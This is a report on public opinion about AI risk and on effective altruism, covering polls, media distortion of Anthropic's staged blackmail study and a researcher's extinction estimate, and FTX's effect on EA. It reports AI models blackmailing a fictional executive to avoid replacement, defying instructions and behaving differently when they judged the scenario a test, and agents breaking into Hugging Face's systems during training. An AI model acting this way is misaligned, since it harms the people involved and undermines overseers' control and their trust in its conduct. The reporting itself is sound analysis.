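| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
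| AI is very important to my vote (Pew Research Center) | Published 8 October 2026 | 54% | 34% | 20 |
| High risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH) | October 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 |

(The Politico row sorts people by their vote in 2024, and the row on voting sorts them by which party's candidates they support for Congress.)

The last three gaps are the largest, which could mean that the parties moved further apart once politicians took sides. Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race. Trump has also called the warnings a "hoax". But the questions differ, and the last three gaps count only people who gave a strong answer. Politicians also don't divide neatly by party. Sanders appeared with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, at a Washington forum on AI on 15 September.

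The most extreme belief in the Politico poll, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, was the least partisan, with 17% on each side holding it. CBS News also found that views of AI didn't closely follow partisanship, and that optimists and pessimists differed in their expectations about jobs. Republicans and Democrats therefore seem to disagree less about whether AI is frightening than about how serious and urgent the problem is.

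### Britain

British polls suggest a similar rise in attention. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in the week of the warnings. Later that month, the polling firm Opinium asked whether people had changed their behaviour. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reported that almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings such as an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. The great majority had cut down rather than stopped.

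This is the only poll here that measures anything like action, and it is weak evidence. People often misremember how much they use something and are poor judges of why they changed. Many were also reluctant to use AI before the resignation. When King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in April, five months earlier, 48% said they would rather avoid technologies that use AI, and 41% were afraid of it. Someone who never much liked chatbots could easily say the news made him use them less, when he was already cutting back. Records of actual use would be a much better test.

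In the Opinium poll, 69% of British adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. In answer to another question, 37% favoured pausing the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and 18% favoured stopping their development altogether.

### Jobs, data centres and hackers

Americans had other reasons besides extinction to dislike AI. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that inequality would grow. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

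Worry about jobs rose before September. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University that AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs grew from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). That rise came before the summer's hacks and the resignation, and most of it came before *The AI Doc* opened.

Data centres may be an even stronger source of hostility. A Cook Political Report poll of 37 swing districts, reported in Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*, found that 63% of voters opposed building a data centre in their community, including 44% who were strongly opposed. An Associated Press poll published on 16 September found that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Around 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres, with little difference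 between the parties.

Opposition to data centres and fear of extinction may be separate worries or parts of one general mood. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that they are "two distinct channels of opposition" to AI. That is plausible, because someone can object to a data centre using up the town's water without having any view about superintelligence. But other evidence suggests one mood. In the CBS result, people who expect AI to take jobs were also gloomier about it in other respects, and the answers to Yahoo/YouGov were contradictory. If much of the reported fear of extinction is general dislike of AI, a poll showing more of that fear could partly reflect anger about layoffs or electricity prices.

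The effect of the warnings is hardest to separate from that of the hacks, because Coxon's supporters used the hacks as evidence. Rakesh Shah, a vice president at the cybersecurity company Quest Software, told the Wall Street Journal that the Anthropic posts and the Hugging Face break-in had changed the conversation among customers. The hacks alone didn't set the Wikipedia record in July, but nobody can say whether the resignation would have set it in September without them.

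### Did the effect last?

The October polls show that AI stayed in the news and on people's minds, but not whether fear of extinction rose, held or faded, because neither Pew Research Center's list of voting issues nor ABC's list of risks repeats a question from September. A one-week jump in salience often disappears when the news moves on, and by October the midterm campaign was competing for attention.

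Repeating the Yahoo/YouGov question of October 2025 word for word would be a good test. Pew Research Center's question about concern and excitement will also be useful, because it has run every year since 2021 and the latest survey dates from June. If the warnings had a lasting effect, the 2027 figure should be clearly above 52%, unless conservatives' worry again falls as fast as liberals' rises.

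## What gets lost between a research finding and its audience?

Two widely repeated claims about AI risk came from Anthropic staff. In a 2025 test, AI models blackmailed a fictional executive in up to 96% of runs. In September 2026, a senior researcher put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Journalists mostly quoted both accurately, but several left out that the researcher considers current models low-risk. The 96% figure also means little without the test conditions. It is much harder to tell what the public understood, because pollsters usually ask how worried people are and seldom what they think the warning was.

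### The blackmail test

The story began in May 2025 with the system card for Claude 4, in which Anthropic described how it had tested its new models. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage about a test in which researchers let Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. "In these scenarios" the model would often threaten to reveal the affair. Willison called this one of the card's most entertaining details and said it had attracted a lot of media attention.

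The full study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, followed in June. The researchers had a model play Alex, an AI agent that handled email for an invented company and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, they told it its primary goal was to serve American interests. It could learn from the emails that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace it that day with a system that had opposite goals, and that Johnson was cheating on his wife.

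The researchers then closed off the honest alternatives by implying in the emails that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. They never told a model to blackmail anyone, but they kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Then they ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. The table gives the share of runs that ended in blackmail for six of the models.

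| Model | Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the main version, the blackmail rate averaged about 62% across all 16 models, and four models were at 15% or below. The 96% figure describes two models in a scenario that researchers had adjusted to bring out blackmail. But they had adjusted it for Claude, and most of the other companies' models still resorted to blackmail, which is a good reason to take the result seriously.

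Some of the less familiar details make the result look worse. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, it still did so in 37% of runs. In another version they asked it to decide first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Johnson in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. (Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not match what actually drives its behaviour.)

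Anthropic itself was the first to highlight only some of its results. It stated at the top that models from every developer had misbehaved "in at least some cases" when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. But its opening chart shows only five models, all with blackmail rates of 79% or higher, and the chart of all 16 comes much later. A reader who saw only the first chart would think that nearly every model blackmails people at least three times out of four.

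Within days, TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) made the finding sound more certain. It described the experiments as stress tests in simulated companies, but said that under sufficient pressure leading models "will choose to perform harmful actions". This overstates the behavior of GPT-4o, which chose blackmail in about one run in seven.

By September 2026 the test was getting only a phrase in stories about other things. *‘AI could kill all humans’*, in the Indian business daily Financial Express, mentioned models "engaging in blackmail in simulated environments", and *Why are companies unable to do anything*, in the British newspaper Eastern Eye, mentioned "simulated blackmail". Neither phrase explains the set-up, but readers can tell from "simulated" that there was no real victim, which is most of what they need to know.

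Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is creating AI anxiety for us?", 2026) argues that headlines and short videos reported the 96% blackmail rate without the experimental conditions. That is plausible, but the article cites no examples. Its own account is also selective. It gives the 96% and 80% rates and the zero in the control runs, but omits the models that seldom resorted to blackmail and the runs in which Claude ignored a direct instruction.

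Huxiu also repeated Anthropic's June 2025 statement that nobody had seen this behaviour in real deployments. A year later, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during training and tests. The agents weren't blackmailing anyone, and this wasn't an ordinary commercial deployment, so the statement may still have been true. But a reader in September 2026 could easily have concluded that AI systems misbehave only in staged experiments. Eastern Eye avoided giving that impression by describing the summer's real incidents next to the simulated ones.

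### One estimate in two posts

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, research on making AI systems act as people intend, at Anthropic. On 9 September 2026 he replied on X to Jacob Coxon's resignation. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In a separate post he said the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

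HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) embedded both posts, so its readers could see his full statement. Anyone who shared only the first post left out part of it. There was also no press release combining the two. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Anthropic had not issued a corporate response to the resignation, so reporters worked directly from X.

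The first post was also loosely worded. Hubinger went from "we" to "I personally" in consecutive sentences, and from "could kill" to a percentage. He almost certainly meant the chance that AI will kill everyone, but a literal reader might think he meant a 10% chance that it will be *able* to. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the ambiguity by quoting him.

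The time frame changed first. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by reporting that three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon had written about the end of the decade, but Hubinger's estimate covered ten years, to 2036. Moving it to 2030 shortens the period to about four years, so his probability no longer applies. Further down, Axios quoted Hubinger's words and explained that nobody was calling AI an imminent threat. *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, in the newsletter The Rundown AI, pointed out that the two men gave different dates.

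Other coverage attributed the estimate to the wrong source. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar paraphrased Hubinger as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance", which made his personal estimate sound like his company's. The host, Geoff Bennett, then seemed to credit a "roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon. The Next Web explained that the figure was Hubinger's own, not a company forecast or a measurement, but called him a "serving executive" when he leads a research team. The Indian broadcaster NDTV said in *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* that the estimate was not Anthropic's.

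Something similar happened to his colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks was posting in a personal capacity, but Axios quoted him by his job title without saying so.

Coverage changed the number less than it changed the time frame or the speaker. Maxwell (2026), writing for the San Francisco site SFist, turned "more than 10%" into "10%" in the headline *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. The page's summary mentioned that current risks are low but added that the danger applied "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger hadn't stated. That condition makes his estimate sound milder, since he had just written that Anthropic had no plan for the safeguards that would matter. Fox 11 Los Angeles left the probability out of its headline, *AI could wipe out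 humanity in a decade, researcher warns*, and put it in the text below.

The most common omission was Hubinger's view of current models. CBS News, The Next Web and PBS all left it out, though on PBS Bennett and Ramkumar explained clearly that the fear concerned much more capable future systems. Some reporters may have finished their stories before the second post appeared, but that can't explain why LBC repeated the estimate without Hubinger's view later in September. Space wasn't the problem either, because Manx Radio, which carried a Sky News report, included the point in its third sentence, and NDTV fitted it into a short article.

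Opponents of the AI companies also changed the claim. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, titled his response "Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People". Hubinger was describing a danger that he works to prevent, not making a threat.

### From a clip to the comments

CBS Evening News put Hubinger's estimate in a TikTok video, which drew hundreds of thousands of reactions. The South African site Briefly News then covered the video in *Shut It Down* (2026), which called Hubinger a "former" Anthropic researcher and argued that his words carried weight because he was a former insider. He still worked there, which matters to anyone judging his motives, since critics accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing. The article also left out his view that current models are low-risk. Its headline put "Shut It Down" in quotation marks before his warning, although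 the phrase comes from a viewer who joked that if AI took money from billionaires and gave it to the poor, "they'd find a way to shut it down".

Another viewer commented, "This means it's already out of control." Hubinger's second post should have prevented that misunderstanding. A third wanted to go back to the 1990s. A journalist picked these three comments from a great many, and people who comment aren't typical viewers, so we can't tell from them how common any reaction was. Researchers could find out by drawing a random sample of comments and coding whether each writer thinks the danger comes from present systems, future ones, or the people who own them.

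Even people who heard the number correctly may have understood it differently from researchers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) argues that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while ordinary people would never accept that risk from a plane. The public's interpretation seems better, because great uncertainty isn't reassuring when one possible outcome is that everyone dies, and Hubinger stressed that he meant the number earnestly. But listeners may not realize that his figure is a judgment about something that has never happened, whereas aviation engineers can estimate risk from millions of past flights. Other serious researchers put the figure far lower.

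### What people took from the warnings

Coxon and Hubinger warned about AI that escapes human control. Later that month, Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose people, 33% chose autonomous agents, 12% had no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm.

This could mean the message got lost. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, so at least 40% of Americans had that concern but didn't choose autonomous AI as the bigger worry. Many of them may picture a terrorist or dictator using AI as a powerful tool. They may also distrust whoever is in charge, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

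But someone could understand Hubinger perfectly and still choose misuse, because he considers present models low-risk and AI-assisted scams are already common. News coverage also mixed misuse with loss of control. LBC's article gave Hubinger's estimate and in the next sentence cited King Charles, who had spoken of the "existential dangers" of AI in the wrong hands. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described a rogue AI that might develop biological weapons "for nefarious actors". Without answers to the same question from before September, the split can't show what the warnings changed.

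To test understanding, pollsters would need different questions. They could ask people who had heard of Hubinger's estimate whether he was speaking for himself or for Anthropic, what period he meant, whether he was describing current or future systems, and whether he thought extinction more likely than not. His two posts give the answers to all four, so responses could be marked right or wrong. Even attentive readers would make some mistakes, as some participants did in Hou and colleagues' comprehension test.

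The answers would help explain why some Britons told Opinium that the warnings had made them use AI less. Some may have cut back as a protest, which would make sense whatever they thought of current models. But anyone who stopped because they thought their chatbot might soon turn on them had missed Hubinger's view of present models.

### The case for leaving things out

Hardly anyone will read Anthropic's study, which has at least 13 appendices. Even people who chose to watch the 80,000 Hours film about *AI 2027* watched less than a third of it on average, so a communicator who insists on every condition will mostly reach people who already care. Voters also don't need every detail for the decisions they face. Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slow development. Someone who wants such standards because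 of the blackmail test would probably still want them if the average rate were 62% instead of 96%. Axios similarly conceded that the September warnings were vague and impossible to check, but argued that members of Congress needed to know that the people building AI see a possible catastrophe.

A message short enough for a ten-second clip can also be accurate. The blackmail finding could be reported as "In a staged test built to leave no honest way out, most AI models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid replacement." Hubinger's view could be reported as "One Anthropic safety lead thinks there is a more than 10% chance that future AI kills everyone within ten years; he rates today's models low-risk."

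People who repeat a message choose what to keep, and they have reasons to choose the most striking part. Huxiu argues that both sides ignored Hubinger's reassurance about current models because neither had a use for it. Supporters of regulation wanted the 10% estimate, and sceptics such as Elon Musk, who called the affair a "psyop", wanted a story about manipulation. Huxiu wrongly says Hubinger gave the estimate and the reassurance in the same passage, which makes the omission look more deliberate than it may have been. Leaving out a study's conditions also helps the sceptics. A viewer who hears that AI blackmails people 96% of the time, then learns that researchers had closed off every other option, may well dismiss the whole finding, including the 37% of runs in which Claude disobeyed a direct instruction.

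Whether an omission matters depends on whether the missing detail would change what a listener expects or does.

| What went missing | What the listener gets wrong | Does the meaning change? |
|---|---|---|
| The executive was fictional | Thinks an AI system blackmailed a real person | Yes |
| Researchers closed off the honest options | Thinks AI blackmails people whenever it can | Yes |
| Rates ran from 0% to 96% | Thinks all models behave alike | Only for claims about a particular model |
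| The names, the company and the number of runs | Nothing | No |
| "More than" 10% | Thinks the estimate is slightly lower | Hardly |
| The percentage itself | Can't tell a 1% risk from a 50% risk | Yes |
| "Next decade", not "this decade" | Expects the danger by 2030 instead of 2036 | Yes |
| Hubinger was speaking for himself | Takes his number for a company forecast | Yes for the number, less for the worry, which colleagues share |
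| Current models are low-risk | Thinks today's chatbots could kill everyone | Yes |

How much this omission matters depends on the listener. Manx Radio reported that the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham calling for a new multinational treaty on AI. A treaty would mainly concern future systems, so Jones's argument works just as well without the point about current ones. But a parent deciding whether a teenager should use a chatbot for homework needs that point more than the 10% figure.

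## Who has heard of effective altruism, and what did the FTX scandal change?

Nearly every American has heard something about AI, but only one or two in a hundred can say roughly what effective altruism (EA) is. Most of those few like it. The 2022 collapse of FTX, the crypto exchange founded by EA's most famous donor, hardly changed public opinion of the movement, because so few people knew about both. It did far more harm inside EA, where more than 30% of the members who answered a survey said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures.

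### Counting the people who really know

The most careful figures come from Pulse, Rethink Priorities' repeated survey of what American adults think about effective giving and causes such as AI risk. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation close to the effective altruism movement, and it also surveys the movement's members. About 5,600 adults answered the second wave between February and April 2025. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, income, race, education, region and party.

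Respondents first saw a list of terms and picked the ones they had heard of. Rethink Priorities estimates that 12% of American adults would pick "effective altruism". But the list also included "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up, and 8% claimed to have heard of that too.

Anyone who picked EA then had to say whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and those who said yes had to explain it in their own words. The researchers' permissive standard required only an allusion to some of EA's core ideas. Their stringent standard required an unmistakable reference to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal connected with the movement. Definitions copied from the internet didn't count. Between 1% and 2% of adults met the permissive standard, and about 1% or slightly fewer met the stringent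 one.

Of every 1,000 adults, 120 would say they had heard of EA, and only 10 to 20 could explain it even loosely. That leaves at least five out of six claims that the researchers could not confirm. This test may be a little harsh, because some people will have seen the phrase in an article and remembered nothing else, and others may know what it means but not bother to type an explanation.

Subtracting the 8% who claimed to recognise the lure, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", from the 12% who claimed to have heard of effective altruism leaves 4%, which is still at least twice the permissive estimate. The subtraction probably removes too few false claims, because "effective" and "altruism" sound more natural together and are easier to falsely recognise. If 15 people in 1,000 really know what EA is, 105 of the 120 claims must come from the 985 who don't, a false-claim rate of about 11%.

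The raw figure would also miss real changes. If the number of people who know what EA is doubled from 15 to 30 in 1,000, and the other 970 kept falsely claiming awareness at the same rate, the raw figure would rise only from 12% to about 13.4%. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 2 points at that level, so the doubling could easily look like noise.

Polls that don't check whether respondents know what effective altruism is can make it look better known and more popular than it is. In 2023, YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism and that 81% of those approved of it. Most of those who approved were probably reacting to the pleasant words in the name rather than to the movement.

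The same problem affects other names connected with the movement. The table shows what share of adults said they had heard of each.

| Name | Kind | Claimed to have heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors Without Borders | Organisation | 63% |
| OpenAI | Organisation | 62% |
| Gates Foundation | Organisation | 59% |
| "Effective giving" | Term | 21% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of FTX | Person | 20% |
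| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Person | 18% |
| FTX | Organisation | 16% |
| "Effective altruism" | Term | 12% |
| Sam Harris, a podcaster who has often promoted EA ideas | Person | 12% |
| "Globally Neutral Advocacy" | Invented term | 8% |
| GiveWell | Organisation | 6% |
| "Longtermism" | Term | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Organisation | 4% |
| Giving What We Can | Organisation | Under 3% |
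| 80,000 Hours | Organisation | About 1% |

Longtermism scored lower on recognition than a made-up term, and William MacAskill scored about the same as an invented person, at 1–2%. Harris scored much higher, which fits the earlier evidence on creators, though most people who know his name presumably know it for other reasons.

### What people think of it

Among people who passed either test in 2025, 65–70% felt at least slightly positive about EA and 20–28% felt negative. Only 1–2% of the 5,600 respondents passed, or 56 to 112 people, so the margin of error is roughly 9 to 13 points.

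Results for such a small group can vary widely from one survey wave to the next. For the earlier wave, Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 adults between July and September 2024, and *Pulse 2024* reports that 51% of those who passed the stringent test felt positive about EA and 38% felt negative. By early 2025 the positive share was at least 14 points higher, but Rethink Priorities did not consider the difference reliable, so it is not good evidence that EA has recovered.

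The researchers gave everyone who had not heard of EA a short description of it and asked for their reaction. Of these people, 57% were positive, 36% neutral and 7% negative. The sample was large, but the description used comparing charities as its example, which few people object to, and mentioned AI only at the very end. A description that began with Bankman-Fried or human extinction would surely have drawn a less positive reaction, so the 57% is best read as support for EA as its supporters would describe it.

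Even so, the share of positive answers was slightly smaller than in 2024, mostly because more people chose a neutral answer. The fall was largest among Republicans, older people and people with less formal education. More Democrats than Republicans liked the description (67% against 50%), and few in either party disliked it (4% and 10%). These answers were collected well before the autumn of 2026, when the Trump administration was attacking EA by name.

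Men were two to three times as likely as women to know what EA was, and awareness was highest among people aged 25 to 45, people with high incomes and people with more education. Among people who had been to university, those from a few elite institutions knew more about EA than the rest. Women, Black Americans and Hispanic Americans liked the description of EA more than the average adult did but were less likely to have heard of it. Rethink Priorities sees these groups as a possible audience, but warns that they may like competing ideas just as much.

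### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried said he had gone into finance to make a fortune to give away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". He publicly promoted the movement, and according to AFP's explainer in The Standard, MacAskill reportedly put him in touch with Elon Musk. He was also an early investor in Anthropic. People in EA expected his FTX Foundation to become one of the movement's biggest funders.

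FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after it emerged that customers' deposits had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The foundation closed. In 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Critics of EA thought the scandal had exposed problems with the philosophy as well as with Bankman-Fried. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that EA, and longtermism in particular, gives the very rich moral permission to get richer, and that Bankman-Fried all but admitted this to a journalist after FTX collapsed. Amy Schiller, a fundraiser and academic quoted in AP's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, objects to earning to give because it excuses "any kind of profit-generating activity" so long as the right people redistribute the profits. The objection has some force against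 a movement that made a crypto billionaire its public face, but much less against a dentist who gives away a tenth of her salary, and almost none against comparing charities.

### What the public noticed

By early 2025, 20% of American adults said they had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% of FTX, slightly fewer than the year before. Only 1–2% claimed to know an invented person, so most of the 20% had probably heard of him. That means at least ten times as many Americans knew of Bankman-Fried as could explain effective altruism, the philosophy he promoted. The press covered FTX heavily, but mostly as a story about crypto and fraud, and readers seem to have remembered it that way.

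In June 2023, Ben West, then interim head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, presented the early evidence in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* and concluded that the crash hadn't affected feelings about EA very much overall. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers asked students on American campuses what effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. Most had never come across it. Of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In surveys of the general public, about 1% of people who knew of EA mentioned FTX. When the centre polled the organisers of university EA groups in May 2023, only two brought up FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

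These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. A student could think worse of EA because of FTX and still answer both questions without mentioning FTX. One reader of the post suggested asking students directly whether they had concerns about EA, and what these were. The campus interviews also ended eight months before Bankman-Fried's trial, which put the story back on front pages.

People who know about FTX think less of EA. In the 2025 Pulse survey, among respondents who passed the stringent test, those aware of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4 and the others gave it 5.6. Among those who passed the permissive test, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5. Both differences are statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01), but the second result adds little to the first because everyone who passed the stringent test also passed the permissive one.

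It is harder to say that FTX caused the difference. People who follow financial news may already be more sceptical of ambitious philanthropy. The stringent test also counted a reference to a scandal as proof of awareness, so someone who knows EA only as the cause Bankman-Fried claimed to serve would pass, and would almost certainly rate it low. Coverage of a scandal can thus lower a movement's ratings without changing anyone's mind, by introducing it to people who had no opinion of it before.

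### The damage inside the movement

Rethink Priorities surveyed EA's members in December 2022, a few weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. Their satisfaction with the community had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. About half said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's central organisations, its leaders or its norms. More members thought the community had responded well so far (47%) than badly (21%), and most still trusted its organisations.

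West's post treated this as fairly mild, but several readers disagreed. They pointed out that people who rate a community 3 out of 10 mostly leave it and stop answering its surveys. Nearly all the answers therefore fall between about 7 and 9.5, and a drop of up to one point is large relative to that range. A more detailed breakdown in the comments supports them. Among 951 members with ratings from both before and after the collapse, 43% had become less satisfied, 53% had not changed and 4% had become more satisfied. Of those whose ratings dropped, two-thirds dropped by a single point and 11% by three or more. The average loss across all 951 was about 0.6 points, because most members' ratings had not fallen.

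*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reported average satisfaction with the effective altruism community of 6.77 around the turn of 2024, compared with 6.99 at the end of 2022. (Its 2022 figure is lower than the 7.5 in West's post, so it is safer to compare numbers within one report than between the two.) Over the year, 39% of respondents had become less engaged and 29% more engaged. Almost half (46%) wanted the community to change more as a result of FTX than it had.

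Only 2.5% of respondents said they had stopped donating, and 4.3% had stopped working on EA projects. But 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting the same projects and ideas, and 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA. This may partly explain why so few Americans know the name, and it may mean that the public hears about EA mainly from journalists and opponents.

Members of the movement had other complaints besides FTX. Among those who gave a very important reason for being dissatisfied, 22% named the choice of causes, 20% leadership, 19% diversity and inclusion, 18% scandals and 16% too much focus on AI and the long-term future. Some of the leadership complaints were presumably about FTX too.

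*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) looked at what members did rather than what they said in surveys, using public figures on donations, new pledges, newsletter subscriptions, web traffic, conferences and online courses. The post disputed West's reading of the surveys and found a "broad-based and worrisome deterioration of EA activity" after the collapse. A decline across so many measures is harder to dismiss than a survey answer. Still, these figures can't separate the effect of EA's damaged reputation from the effect of losing FTX's money. When a major funder closes, there will be fewer events and courses the next year even if nobody thinks any worse of the movement.

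People who raised money for EA organisations told West that the biggest effect by far was that the FTX Foundation had stopped giving. A couple of large donors had become more cautious about funding the movement's growth, a few were giving more to fill the gap, and most had hardly changed. One organisation said interest in donating had risen. This evidence is anecdotal, and the fundraisers had some reason to sound calm, but it suggests that donors distinguished between EA as a community and the causes it supports. West guessed that the scandal had barely hurt fundraising for particular causes.

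### Why a national poll can miss it

Of every 1,000 American adults, about 160 have heard of FTX and at most 20 can explain EA. Even if all 20 also knew about FTX and each rated EA one point lower because of it, the average rating across all 1,000 people would fall by 0.02 points, which no poll could detect. EA's members knew both well, and their average satisfaction fell by about 30 times as much.

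A small movement depends less on the other 980 people than on donors, recruits, staff and a few sympathetic people in universities, companies and government, who come largely from the educated, well-paid group most likely to know about EA. Losing one funder the size of FTX can do more harm than the indifference of 250 million people. If 1,000 of Giving What We Can's roughly 11,000 members gave up their pledges, it would lose 9% of its membership, but a national poll would not detect the change.

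Nobody has properly measured opinion of effective altruism (EA) in the groups where it matters most. West had heard that people who work in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. He found this plausible, but suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much their colleagues care about EA's troubles. One of his readers asked for a survey of AI researchers, academics and technology workers, whose view of EA might be much worse than the public's because they know enough to have an opinion but don't have the loyalty that keeps members in the movement.

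### Back in the news

The attacks from Washington in 2026 made EA more prominent than it had been since the trial, and the coverage brought up FTX again. The New Republic's article mentions Bankman-Fried's collapse in its first sentence. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) says that FTX "badly damaged" a movement that had grown steadily until 2022. Such articles link the two for readers who had forgotten the scandal or never connected it with EA. The Pulse figures from early 2025 predate this coverage and may well understate how many Americans now make that connection.

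The movement's own account is more optimistic. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November that "We're on an up right now" and that people were curious about EA, citing attendance at a mid-October conference in New York. Attendance is some evidence about committed members, among whom the scandal did most of its damage, but little evidence about anyone else. AP also describes a revival of EA-style giving as AI companies create new fortunes, so the movement may again depend on a few people who got rich quickly in one industry.

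Recent coverage still links effective altruism to FTX. In November 2026 Jacobin, a socialist magazine hostile to EA, reported that Manifund, a funding platform in the movement, had hired Caroline Ellison, the former chief executive of Alameda Research, to its administrative staff. Ellison had been convicted for her part in the FTX fraud. According to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), the decision caused "considerable uproar". Most Americans would not have known what Manifund was or whom it had hired.

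## How did effective altruism become linked in the press with AI doom?

Journalists were linking effective altruism (EA) with fears of an AI catastrophe by late 2023, and in September 2026 the Trump administration turned the link into a political attack. The link is partly true, since donors close to EA funded much of the early work on AI safety and Anthropic's founders have friends and family in the movement. Critics infer that the warnings about AI are coordinated, insincere or both. They have some evidence that people in AI safety helped to publicise Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, but almost no evidence that anyone was faking their fear.

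### From Politico to the Pentagon

In October 2023 Politico ran a story headlined "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington". It reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had funded the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in three federal departments and on two congressional committees. The financial blog Naked Capitalism drew attention to the story in *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), and in the full headline accused the network of creating policies that favour Silicon Valley. Critics then suspected EA of serving the technology industry, whereas many of today's critics accuse it of trying to stifle that industry.

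On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism (EA). Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had sat on the board of an EA charity. Many reporters therefore presented the dismissal as a revolt by people who thought Altman was moving too fast. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal later concluded that the board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but Toner also said afterwards that Altman had withheld information from the board. The story of an EA revolt had spread months before either account came out.

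Politico returned to the subject in December, when Bordelon (2023) reported in *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult obsessed with AI* that the movement's billionaires were pouring money into Washington. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, which appears to be the same story under another headline, describes "a small army of adherents" who dominated how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. By the end of 2023, the words "cult", "billionaires" and "doomsday" had all appeared in a mainstream political outlet.

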